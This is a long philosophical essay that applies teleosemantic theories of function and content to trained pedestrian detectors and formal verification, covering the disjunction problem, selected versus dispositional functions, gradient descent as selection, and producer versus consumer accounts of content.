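# Teleosemantics and engineered perception: what a detector's outputs mean and when they are wrong

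## A detector's outputs and the question of what they mean

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories about what makes one thing stand for another. According to these theories, a state of an animal or a machine gets its meaning from a purpose, which comes from a history of selection, such as evolution or learning. Philosophers developed these theories for brains and animal signals, but engineering also involves selection. A perception module turns a system's raw sensor data into reports such as "pedestrian at this place", and training produces a modern module by keeping some settings and discarding others. Do the module's reports mean what the training process, or the people behind it, selected them to indicate? Is a wrong report false in the way a belief can be? The answers matter in practice because the people who must show that a car is safe write rules about pedestrians, while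 the car's software handles only reports.

### From labelled images to a braking command

A car might have a forward-facing camera, a pedestrian detector that processes each image, and an emergency braking controller. When the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path and within braking distance, the controller brakes. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculated that this distance is 22 metres for a car travelling at 30 km/h. The total includes the stopping distance on a slippery surface, the distance the car covers during 0.4 seconds of processing, and six metres of fixed allowances.

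The detector is a neural network that computes numerical outputs from pixel values using millions of adjustable weights. It learns to detect pedestrians from labelled examples rather than from a written definition. Annotators make the labels by drawing a box around each pedestrian in thousands of street images. During training, a program runs the network on a few images at a time and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the network's output departs from the labels. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more images. Feifel and colleagues trained their detector for up to 50,000 rounds on CityPersons, a standard collection of labelled street scenes. Their loss had terms for the position of each pedestrian's centre, the pedestrian's height and a small correction to the position. From each run they kept the saved version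 with the lowest miss rate on a separate set of images, so they chose the version using a different measure from the one used to adjust the weights.

For each image, a trained network produces many candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and only boxes that score above it become reports. The choice of threshold can greatly change how many objects a detector misses. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran several detectors on images containing 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. With the weights and images unchanged, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the share of pedestrians missed from 7.17% to 60.62% for ALFNet and from 1.20% to 10.80% for Cascade R-CNN.

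To count errors, engineers lay the reported boxes over the labelled ones. A reported box *b* matches a labelled box *g* when the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together:

area(*b* ∩ *g*) / area(*b* ∪ *g*) ≥ 0.5

A miss is a labelled pedestrian with no matching report, and a false alarm is a report with no matching label. "Misdetection" covers both. Because reports are compared with the labels, a correct report of a pedestrian the annotator overlooked counts as a false alarm. Feifel and colleagues distinguish false alarms in which the box is slightly misplaced on a real pedestrian from "ghost detections", which have no pedestrian nearby. They consider ghost detections far more disruptive for an automated car.

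Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. For each of their 44 trained detectors, the same researchers looked for the threshold at which it missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within braking distance. Even the best detector by this measure produced about one ghost detection for every two images at that setting, and seven of the 44 each missed one of the 348 nearby pedestrians however low the threshold was. Braking systems face the same trade-off. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system in which radar locates an obstacle and a camera check confirms it. With a low threshold, the system braked in all 33 staged threats, but also in all three sessions that contained no threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a rate of false braking, but they show that it can happen at a cautious setting. A threshold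 tuned in one set of conditions may also not work as well in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, concludes that changed conditions hurt a detector mainly by causing more misses.

### What the verifier's symbol stands for

A verifier tries to prove that a system meets a requirement in every situation that a model of it covers, whereas a tester samples some of them. To verify the requirement "if a pedestrian is ahead, the car brakes", the verifier writes *p* for "a pedestrian is ahead" and *b* for "the car brakes", then tries to prove that *b* follows whenever *p* holds. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls *p* an atomic proposition, which is a statement that is either true or false in each state of the system. A labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions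 that are true in it. Anyone with a floor plan can supply that function for "the robot is in the lab", one of the survey's examples.

No floor plan settles when *p* is true. The verifier could count *p* as true whenever the detector has issued a report. The requirement then concerns a few lines of controller code and may well be easy to prove, but the same proof would hold for a car that runs over everyone its detector misses. Or the verifier could count *p* as true whenever a person is actually standing in the car's path. This gives the requirement people care about, but proving it takes a premise that connects reports with people, and formulating that premise requires deciding what a report is supposed to stand for.

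Writing the premise directly in terms of pixels is impractical. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, called a formal specification for a perception component "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why with the example of a stop sign. A rule over pixels would have to capture every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear, and anyone who could write such a rule would not need machine learning. They propose training a second network to recognise stop signs and then proving that whenever this network outputs "yes", the driving network outputs "decelerate". A computer can check that statement, but it is about the two networks, and it applies to stop signs only to the extent that the second network's "yes" represents a stop sign.

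*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems component by component, handles its own emergency braking example more directly. The proof assumes that the perception system's output gives the distance to the car in front to within a stated error. The output's meaning is part of this assumption. Someone decided that the number stands for the distance to a car, and the proof relies on that decision.

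### Content and the room for error

Philosophers call what a state stands for its content. For a state such as a belief or a detector's report, the content is the condition under which the state is correct. Misrepresentation happens when the state occurs but that condition does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether that belief is true depends on both the weather and what the belief is about. If it had been the belief that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false. Similarly, whether a detector's report is wrong depends on both what is in the street and the report's content. Identifying a misdetection requires only a set of labels and a matching rule, so it is an open question whether misdetections and misrepresentations are the same events.

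Some signs cannot be wrong. Tree rings indicate a tree's age and smoke indicates fire, and in this sense of "indicate", if there was no fire, the smoke did not indicate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning and contrasts it with the meaning of sentences and thoughts, which can be false. A detector's report also has natural meaning, since it indicates that some box scored above the threshold, and it is never wrong about that. For a verifier to call a report false, the report must also have the kind of meaning that sentences and thoughts have.

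The obvious causal account of meaning, on which a detector's report means whatever triggers it, leaves no room for error. Suppose pedestrians trigger a report, but so does a mannequin that a workman carries across the road. On this account, the report means "pedestrian or mannequin", so it was correct about the mannequin. Any statue, poster or oddly lit bollard that triggers the report becomes part of its content in the same way. This is the disjunction problem, which is named after the "or" and goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work of 1984. Better statistics do not help, since the report correlates more closely with "pedestrian or mannequin" than with "pedestrian". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same difficulty for claims that large AI models converge on a shared picture of reality. They argue that measuring how similarly two models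 arrange their internal activations cannot settle what those activations represent.

Whether a detector's report on a mannequin counts as an error depends on how the street scene was labelled. Waymo's labelling guidelines, which *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces, require annotators to leave mannequins, statues, billboards, posters and reflections unlabelled, so a report on a mannequin finds no matching box and counts as a false alarm. For *CityPersons* (2017), annotators searched each image for such "fake humans" and marked them as regions to ignore, where a report does not count as an error.

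### The teleosemantic answer

A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood. Teleosemantics uses the fact that a thing can fail at its function to explain how a representation can be wrong. In its simplest form, the theory holds that a state represents the condition it has the function of corresponding to, even if other things can trigger it. The state gets this function from the effects that led selection to keep states of its kind.

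Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains the idea with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The eagle call makes other monkeys look up. He supposes that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of their eagle calls. The call still means "eagle", because the benefit that kept it in use came only from the occasions when there was an eagle to avoid, and looking up at other times is wasted effort. Something can therefore trigger a signal often without being part of what the signal means, which is the result a purely causal theory could not give. Emergency braking involves a similar imbalance, since a false alarm causes an unnecessary stop and a miss can cause a death. If the detector was kept in service because it was useful when pedestrians were present, its reports mean "pedestrian", and a report on a mannequin is false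 however often mannequins trigger it.

The idea took shape within a few years in the 1980s. Ruth Millikan set out a general theory of functions and representation in a 1984 book, and later stressed in *Proper functions* that, on her definition, an item's history determines its function and its present dispositions alone do not. Papineau argued in *Representation and Explanation* (1984) that the causal structure of a cognitive mechanism cannot explain what its states mean unless we also consider what its parts are for. He developed the view in a 1987 book, and Michael Devitt, in *Naturalistic representation* (1991), took the book's real aim to be a naturalistic theory of representation that allows for error. Fred Dretske started from information theory and the notion of indication, which cannot be false. In 1986 he proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating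 something. Such a state can fail to fulfil its function by occurring when the thing is absent. These theories disagree about whether the maker or the user of a representation does more to fix its content.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, an early application of the idea to an engineered detector, Dennett (1988) considers the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which accepts quarters and occasionally a metal slug. He argues that only the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users make it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector. A standard machine can't distinguish Panama's quarter-balboa coins from quarters. If the machine is shipped to Panama and the local drinks company chooses the tester for its ability to accept quarter-balboas, then accepting an American quarter becomes an error, even though nothing inside the device has changed. If Dennett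 is right, an engineer could know every weight in a pedestrian detector and still not know what its reports mean.

Fodor dismissed the coin tester as irrelevant on the ground that artifacts have only the meaning people give them. His objection concerns whether a state represents anything in its own right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from the question of what the state represents, given that it represents something. Dennett thought people were in the same position as the machine, and the dispute continues. A verifier can largely ignore it. Even if a report has a correctness condition only because engineers gave it one, the verifier still has to find out what that condition is. Establishing that a detector represents something in its own right would not settle whether its output means "pedestrian" or "pedestrian or mannequin".

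Some people think that error doesn't require a history. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue about interpreting neural networks, gives the teleosemantic account of a network that responds to a cow at night as if it were a horse. One commenter replies that the response is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a flashlight would reveal. This is a serious alternative for systems that make many predictions. But the detector in the braking example outputs a box and a score and predicts nothing further, so the proposal gives little basis for calling its output mistaken unless one also considers the controller that acts on the box.

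Applying teleosemantics to that detector is harder than applying it to the coin tester, because the detector was selected at several stages. Training favoured weights whose outputs agreed with boxes that annotators had placed by following a rulebook. Engineers picked the final version by a benchmark, and Feifel and colleagues found that the usual benchmark for pedestrian detection can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. The manufacturer wanted a car that does not hit people. Which of these selections fixes what a report means? Given an answer, is every misdetection a misrepresentation, even a miss, where the detector issues no report that could be false? And can the verifier use the answer to derive a condition to check before the car is on the road, or only to describe what went wrong afterwards?

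## How a trained module can have a function

Selection can give a detector's reports meaning only if the detector underwent the right kind of selection. The philosophers who tie meaning to selection wrote their definitions with hearts and alarm calls in mind. It isn't obvious that those definitions cover training, in which a program adjusts ten million parameters to reduce a loss.

### Functions as past effects

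A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a test that separates the two. By this test, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts exist because they pump, and the thumping plays no part in explaining why they exist.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objected that the "because" in Wright's account does not refer to the past. On his account, a heart can be there now because hearts pump now, and he never explained how one fact about the present could cause another. Millikan's own definition refers to past performances, and so does the one Karen Neander published in 1991. Neander's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is for physiology. On this definition, an organ's function is whatever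 earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that thereby led natural selection to favour the genes for such organs. More generally, a selected function is an effect that explains why selection kept a thing, or earlier things of its type.

On these definitions, a diseased heart still has the function of pumping because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. This does not follow from definitions based only on a thing's present dispositions (what it would do in various circumstances). The best known of these is Robert Cummins's 1975 definition of a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. On his definition, anything that functions as a pump must be able to pump, so a diseased heart that cannot pump does not have that function and cannot be failing at it. Cummins deliberately set purposes aside, and his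 definition suits an engineer who wants to explain how a working system works. But as Millikan points out, it arguably also gives clouds the function of making rain within the water cycle, even though a cloud that makes no rain is not defective.

A defender of dispositions might reply that a broken can opener counts as a can opener because it resembles normal ones, which do open cans. Millikan doubts that anyone could state the resemblance. Driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle may look unlike any earlier can opener and still be one, even if it doesn't work. Typical members of a kind need not succeed either, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate. Similarly, ALFNet missed most of the pedestrians in the test by Khoshkdahan and colleagues when its threshold was high. At that setting, it is disposed to report only a minority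 of pedestrians, and that disposition gives us no reason to say that it ought to report the rest.

### Direct and derived functions

Millikan wanted one definition of function that would cover organs, words, habits and tools, so she used a general notion of copying. Roloff (2023) sets out the details in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*. One thing is a reproduction of another when it resembles the original because of what the original was like, so that if the original had been different, the copy would have differed in a matching way. A photocopy is a reproduction of a page. A child's left arm is not a reproduction of a parent's, since two parents who both lost their left arms in childhood could still have a child with two arms. Arms and hearts qualify indirectly, because the function of the copied genes is to produce them.

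An item with a character *C* that is standard in its family has *F* as a direct proper function if three conditions hold:

- Some of the item's ancestors did *F*.
- In those ancestors *C* caused *F*, and partly for this reason *C* went together with *F* across a group that also contained things without *C*.
- That correlation helps to explain why the item exists, for instance because it led to more copying.

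The comparison with things that lacked *C* brings in selection. Copying alone is too common to give something a function. The Earth's orbit has no purpose, but Millikan notes that the planet's position and velocity this year reproduce last year's, since different values last year would have led to different values now.

An item can also get its function from whatever made it. If a device has the function of bringing about *F*, and normally does so by making a certain kind of item, then that item has *F* as a derived proper function, even if nothing like it has ever done *F*. The item may be unable to do *F*, because the device may have made it in poor conditions. Millikan recalls the train brake that Christopher Robin made and called very good although it hadn't worked yet. The praise is a joke, but it seems fair to call the thing a brake.

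Derived functions explain how something new can have a function. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff reports the philosopher Ulrich Krohs's objection that Millikan's theory can give functions only to traits that have already been selected for, which excludes novel ones. A newly trained network is novel because nobody has run its exact weights before. But engineers wanted a pedestrian detector and set up a training program to get one, so on Millikan's definition the network has the derived function of reporting pedestrians as soon as training ends, even if it never detects any.

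The easiest way to give a detector a function is to appeal solely to what its engineers intended it to do. Many people who apply teleosemantics to neural networks make a stronger claim, that training itself confers a function, regardless of what anyone intended.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

The argument for the stronger claim has two premises. One is that a thing has the function of producing an effect if selection kept it, or earlier things of its type, because of that effect. The other is that training keeps weights because of their effect on the loss, which falls when the network puts boxes where the labels are. Together they give a detector the function of matching labelled boxes. (Getting from labelled boxes to pedestrians takes a further step, which depends on how the labels relate to the designers' purpose.)

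*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) accepts both premises for language models. It treats training as artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive. It identifies a crucial difference from evolution, which is that mutations are random, whereas a training program adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. The paper dismisses this difference as irrelevant to teleosemantics because either process sets a clear goal and a standard for pursuing it normally. That seems right about this particular difference. If mutations in zebras had tended towards better stripes, selection could still have favoured the zebras with the best ones.

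A more serious difference is that gradient descent has no population. At each step the program holds one network and computes

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program calculates this from a single network's outputs, without building the slightly different networks or comparing them. So Millikan's comparison condition has no obvious group to apply to. Her copying condition is met, since different old weights would have led to correspondingly different new ones. A training run is thus more like the Earth in its orbit, a single system changing over time, than like a herd of zebras. An evolutionary algorithm, which scores many variants of a network and copies the best, would meet both conditions, but engineers rarely train detectors that way.

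One reply is that earlier versions of the module are the missing rivals. They lacked the useful trait and performed worse, so the training program changed them. This makes training more like an animal's learning than the evolution of a species, and philosophers have long disputed whether learning creates functions.

In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) argues that an activity is a function if it contributed to a thing's differential reproduction *or* its differential retention within a population. His main example, as Roloff reports it, is an octopus with a neuron that responds to crabs. The neuron has two synapses of equal strength, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and the pain signal inhibits the attack synapse. From then on the octopus retreats. Nothing has reproduced,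 but the retreat synapse was retained over the attack synapse because of what it does. Garson concludes that causing retreat from crabs is now its function, and that it would be malfunctioning if it failed to do so. He considers it arbitrary to require copying, because the theory explains this case just as well without that requirement.

Dropping the requirement may attribute functions to too many things. Hard stones on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but withstanding the waves is not the function of their hardness. This is a problem for the first premise of the argument as well as for Garson. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) responds by defining a population as a group of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Stones mostly wear away independently, so they would generally not count as a population. Roloff (2023), writing before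 this revision, argued that the generalised theory had no workable notion of a population, and that functions based on persistence would be marginal cases at best because they explain less.

The weights of a network fit Garson's new definition fairly well. If one connection already gives the right output, little error remains, and the program barely adjusts another connection that could have done the same work. What happens to each connection therefore depends on the other, much as with the two synapses. The fit is weaker in another respect, because a training step typically changes every weight and removes none, so no connection outlasts another. What persists is a setting, or a disposition of the whole network, and it is hard to call that an individual in a population.

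Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids the difficulty by not requiring a population for learning. He calls an output a stabilised function of a system if producing it has been systematically stabilised through evolutionary success, through learning from feedback, or, for organisms, through helping the individual survive. A person who earns points for pressing one key when a certain picture appears comes to press it reliably. The points earned earlier explain why, and the explanation doesn't have to include why points matter to anyone. Likewise, the loss explains why a detector puts boxes where it does, whatever the reason for choosing that loss. Shea also lets near misses count as feedback. This suits training because the kind of loss Feifel and colleagues used falls a little when a predicted centre moves a little closer to the labelled one.

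Shea adds that an output helps fix content only if the system produces it robustly, that is, across a range of inputs and despite disturbances. He illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line. An internal setting determines where the machine stops. The setting changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a power source, and then the setting stays fixed. From then on, the machine returns to the power source from any starting point, and stopping elsewhere is a failure. A trained detector resembles this machine, because its weights changed until its boxes matched the labels, and it now finds people in positions and clothes that were not in the training images. Of the theories in which function depends on history, Shea's gives gradient descent the most straightforward role, by treating training as learning.

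In classical conditioning, an animal learns without feedback to associate things that occur together. Shea holds that until such an association guides behaviour, its only function is the very general one of tracking something useful. Many detectors start from weights trained for a different task on general collections of images. On Shea's view, the function of the features learned at that stage would have little to do with pedestrians until training on street scenes put them to use.

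### Selection among runs and checkpoints

Engineers also select in the literal sense, as Feifel and colleagues did when they kept only the best saved version from each training run. If a manufacturer then copies such a version into every car it sells, the case meets all of Millikan's conditions, whether or not gradient descent itself counts as selection. The saved version is an ancestor of the copies, it found pedestrians in the test images, other versions with different weights found fewer, and this difference explains why the copies exist.

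However, choosing among finished versions explains why this network is in the car instead of one from a few hundred training steps earlier, but not why either can find people. Training had already given both that ability. If two versions differ only in how often they miss distant pedestrians, choosing between them favours only the detection of distant pedestrians. The module's full function therefore seems to need training or the engineers' purpose as well.

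Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make a similar argument about large language models. They think these models clearly go through something like learning, but find it less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that the many choices made in designing and implementing a model amount to selection at least as much as such choices do for other artefacts. They add that on theories like Shea's, learning may be enough without selection.

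Philosophers writing about language models are mainly concerned with whether the function that training produces has anything to do with the world. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and it succeeds when its prediction matches the text. Many models are then trained further on people's rankings of their answers, which are based partly on truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this later stage can give a model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one is a misrepresentation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes the two stages in the same way using Shea's theory. On this account, the function depends on what caused the weights to change. When the most likely continuation of a text is false, next-token training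 cannot detect that, so it cannot have selected against falsehood. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it hard to identify a function in next-token prediction that is directed at the world.

Images alone do not solve this problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, and conclude that nothing obvious in its training could give it a function concerning the things pictured. A detector also learns from pictures that people have marked up, but its annotators follow a rulebook under which some boxes count as wrong. CLIP's captions came from the web, where nobody had to write them to a common standard. The detector's annotators also draw boxes where they see pedestrians, so pedestrians in the street helped to cause the adjustments to its weights. By the test in the 2025 paper, this puts the detector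 closer to a language model trained on human rankings than to one trained only to continue text.

### Functions that people assign

Some philosophers think that a tool's function does not come from selection. Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes argued in 2003 that theories based on past selection do not explain innovation well, since the first telephone had a function before there were any successful telephones to copy. They start from a use plan, a series of actions by which a user achieves a goal with the artefact. The artefact has a function relative to the plan if people have good reason to believe that it has a capacity that makes the plan work, and if designers developed the plan and passed it on to users. A detector's use plan might include mounting the camera at a given height and sending the boxes to a braking controller. Someone who points the same camera at a ski slope is not following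 the plan. The account fits engineering practice well, but because it ties function to justified belief, it less easily explains how a device that everyone knows is broken can still have a function.

Beth Preston keeps the historical account. In *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998), she distinguished an artefact's proper function, which comes from a history of people reproducing it for some effect, from its system function, which is the role it currently plays, as in Cummins's account. In her view, a new prototype has only a system function. If she is right, the first pedestrian detector of a new design cannot malfunction in the full sense until people have begun to copy it for its success. On Millikan's account, it can malfunction from the start, because it derives a function from its makers' purposes.

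In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske observed that a car's fuel gauge indicates the amount of petrol in the tank, but also the current in a wire and the downward force on the bolts that hold the tank to the frame. A mechanic could examine every part of the gauge and find nothing that makes it represent the petrol rather than the force on the bolts. It represents only the petrol because people gave it the function of indicating petrol. Dretske contrasted such instruments with animals, whose sensory states have functions that do not depend on anyone's interests. A pedestrian detector is an instrument in this sense, at least if training does not give it a function of its own.

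For a verifier, most of these theories are similar because they place the facts that determine a detector's function outside the device. A detector may have the function of reporting pedestrians because of a use plan, a tradition of manufacture or a decision by its makers. Only Cummins's account locates function in what the system can do now, and it cannot describe a broken detector as failing at its job.

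### Identical weights with different histories

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect physical duplicate of him. Swampman walks, talks and seems to recognise Davidson's friends, but he has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. If meaning requires a history of selection, his thoughts are about nothing. Many people find this consequence of defining function by history hard to accept, and Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls it by far the scariest threat to the standard theory.

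Software makes the case less exotic, because exact duplicates are ordinary. Three versions bear on detectors.

Suppose a random number generator produces a file of weights that matches a trained pedestrian detector bit for bit. This is too improbable to happen, but the case separates how well a network performs from how it came about. The random network detects pedestrians exactly as well as the trained one. On the historical view, however, it has no function because it has no training history, so its reports have no content and missing a pedestrian is not a failure of any kind.

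Shea accepts a similar conclusion for a monkey that forms by accident. In his example, one such monkey grasps grapes when it sees them, and another reliably grasps 15 degrees to the right of them. He argues that when the monkeys first form, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. After they have lived for a while, grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and shaped its habits, so that grasping now has a function. A detector whose weights no longer change cannot acquire a function through learning in this way, however long it runs. But an engineer could find the chance network, test it and install it because it detects pedestrians, and that choice would give it a function.

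The historical view easily handles the everyday case of copying a trained network. When a factory writes the weight file to a new car's computer, the copy would have been different if the original had been different, so it is a reproduction in Millikan's sense and has the same function as the original. If a copying error corrupts the file and the car's detector stops detecting anything, the detector still has that function and is malfunctioning. The chance network and the factory copy can therefore contain the same bits, even though only the copy's reports can be false.

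Reuse is the version most likely to occur in practice. A firm that makes shop mannequins might want to count them on a conveyor belt. It tries an old pedestrian detector, finds that mannequins reliably trigger it, and installs it for that reason. Reporting a mannequin was an error in the street but is now correct, and reporting a worker who walks past is now an error. This is Dennett's case of the coin tester in Panama, with a neural network in place of the tester. The theories disagree about when the change happens. If the installer's purpose is enough, it happens on the first day. If function requires selection for the new effect, it happens only after the firm has kept or copied the detector because it counted well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the theory on which recent selection overrides earlier selection, so that a penguin's flipper no longer has the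 function of flight. None of these versions gives a precise date for the change, though a manufacturer that moves a detector from one car model to another might want one.

Millikan answers the objection from accidental duplicates by comparing a duplicate with fool's gold. It has the features by which people recognise purposes, but it has no purposes. She argues that in the actual world nothing so intricate arises without a history of selection, so a thing's present abilities are as good a sign of function as red litmus paper is of acid. But those abilities don't give the thing its function, just as turning litmus red isn't what makes something an acid. She adds that no part of the duplicate could be defective, since nothing sets a standard for it. Neander made a related point in 1996 about an accidental cow. Biologists classify organisms and their parts partly by descent, so anyone who says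 that such a cow has a heart with a function is already departing from biology. According to Demski (2025), in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, David Papineau replies that teleosemantics resembles the claim that water is H₂O. That claim has to be true of the actual world, and an imagined liquid that behaves like water is no evidence against it.

These replies work better against Swampman than against the mannequin counter. Nobody will meet a network formed by chance, but firms reuse software all the time. The network keeps the abilities that identify it as a pedestrian detector after it has started a different job, so those abilities no longer indicate its function. The litmus test is therefore least reliable where an engineer might most need it, although the historical theory still yields a sensible result in this case.

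### Theories without history

Other philosophers have tried to explain functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. Timothy Schroeder holds that a thing has a function if a system regulates it towards some state, as the body regulates its temperature. On his theory, a state represents prey if a regulating system would change that state whenever it failed to correspond to prey.

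A detector fits neither theory neatly. It has no fitness, so Nanay's proposal would need a substitute for fitness, such as the safety of the car. During training, a program does correct the network's outputs, as Schroeder requires. But once the weights are fixed and the car is on the road, nothing corrects a wrong report, and it is unclear why the detector should keep its function.

Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma because they rely on dispositions, which appear only in suitable conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, although it will not dissolve in water. So the theorist must say whether the actual conditions count or only standard ones. If the actual conditions count, content disappears too easily. On Schroeder's theory, a blindfold would leave a person's visual states without content, since they would no longer change to match the scene.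 Similarly, if mud covered a detector's lens, its reports would stop being about pedestrians just when a verifier wants to call them false.

If only standard conditions count, something has to make them standard. A clean lens, daylight and a working cable are standard for a camera, while darkness and mud are not. Hundertmark answers that design or selection determines which conditions are standard, which brings back the history the theory was meant to avoid. Millikan had made a similar point in 1989 with the example of a desk lamp, which lights up at the press of a switch unless it is unplugged, underwater or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Averages don't determine what is normal. If they did, throwing every mouse but one into outer space would make exploding the normal disposition of the remaining mouse.

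Hundertmark thinks the best solution is to define functions by what things of a *type* do, as Gualtiero Piccinini does. For Piccinini, a function is a regular contribution that things of a type make to the goals of organisms, including the people who use an artefact. A single blind detector then malfunctions because most detectors of its type work. Hundertmark notes that it is difficult to say what makes something a member of the type without mentioning where it came from. The mannequin counter has exactly the same weights as a pedestrian detector. If weights determine the type, its reports on mannequins are errors even in the mannequin factory. If use determines the type, one has to look outside the network to identify which type it belongs to.

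Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if a past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a certain purpose, as we can predict a grandmaster's moves by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. Swampman's thoughts and the chance network are optimised only in the structural sense. The same is true of a patch of gas whose particles happen for an instant to spell "1+1=2", so anyone who bases meaning on structure has to accept that this patch means something. Demski finds it reasonable to base meaning on either sense and treats the matter as a choice.

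Verifiers may want to use structural optimisation to read a detector's purpose off its weights and behaviour, but the hypothesis that best predicts that behaviour will include the detector's mistakes. If mannequins regularly trigger reports, "this network finds pedestrians and mannequins" predicts the reports better than "this network finds pedestrians", so the disjunction problem returns. One could prefer the simpler hypothesis and treat the reports it doesn't predict as errors. Someone would then have to decide how much predictive accuracy to give up for simplicity, because nothing in the network determines that.

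Interpreting experiments on the inside of a network also depends on knowing how the network was trained. In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues found patterns of activation in two language models that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed these patterns away from the true coordinates, the models became worse at naming the country a city is in, which seems to show that the models use the patterns to represent places. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that both models had learned only to predict text, so success should be measured by how probable an answer was as a continuation, whereas Chen and colleagues measured whether it was true. The activations were the same under either measure, so examining them could not show which measure was right.

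On the historical view, even an inspector who understands every connection in a detector cannot establish from the weights alone what its outputs mean. Inspecting the weights can show which images produce a report and how. It can also give good evidence about the past, since a network that finds pedestrians was almost certainly trained on pedestrians. But to say that a report on a mannequin is false, the inspector also needs to know what someone trained, chose or installed the detector to do, and has to look for that in records and people's decisions.

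## Whether the producer or the user of an output fixes its content

Philosophers who agree that functions come from history disagree about whether the history of an output's producer or of its consumer determines what the output means. In Millikan's terms, the detector produces a report and the braking controller consumes it. Training shaped how the detector responds to street scenes, while the manufacturer kept the braking system because of what cars did once a report arrived. Whether a report on a mannequin is false can depend on which of these histories is used.

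### Four definitions

In Karen Neander's theory, the function of the system that produces a state fixes what the state represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her theory, a visual system responds to red when an instance of red causes it to enter a certain state. If selection favoured the system partly because it responded to red in this way, it has the function of doing so, and the state represents red.

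Any such state has a whole chain of causes, however. A pedestrian reflects light, the light passes through a lens, and the lens forms an image on a sensor. Selection for responding to the pedestrian is also selection for responding to the light. Neander therefore adds a clause that favours the distant cause. A state *R* of a sensory system *S* has the content "*C* is present", and not "*P* is present" for some nearer cause *P*, when two conditions hold:

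- Selection favoured *S* for producing *R* in response to *C*.
- If selection also favoured *S* for producing *R* in response to *P*, it did so because responding to *P* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

A detector responds to bodies in the street by responding to patterns of light, and not the other way round, so its reports are about the bodies rather than the light.

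The clause deals with a difficulty that Dretske raised in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them along the Earth's magnetic field, down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. It is unclear whether the state of their magnets then misrepresents where the oxygen is or correctly represents the local magnetic field. Adding a light sensor would not settle the matter, because the state could still represent "this magnetic field or that level of light". Similarly, if a car has radar as well as a camera, a report could still mean only "this image or that echo".

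Millikan gives the consumer a much larger role. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer and one or more consumers that evolution or learning has fitted to work together, and it belongs to a set of related representations. A beaver warns others of danger by slapping the water with its tail, and they dive. The place and time of the slap correspond to the place and time of the danger. Millikan calls this systematic correspondence a mapping rule. A detector's boxes have one too, since moving a box to the left in the image moves the pedestrian's reported position to the left in the street.

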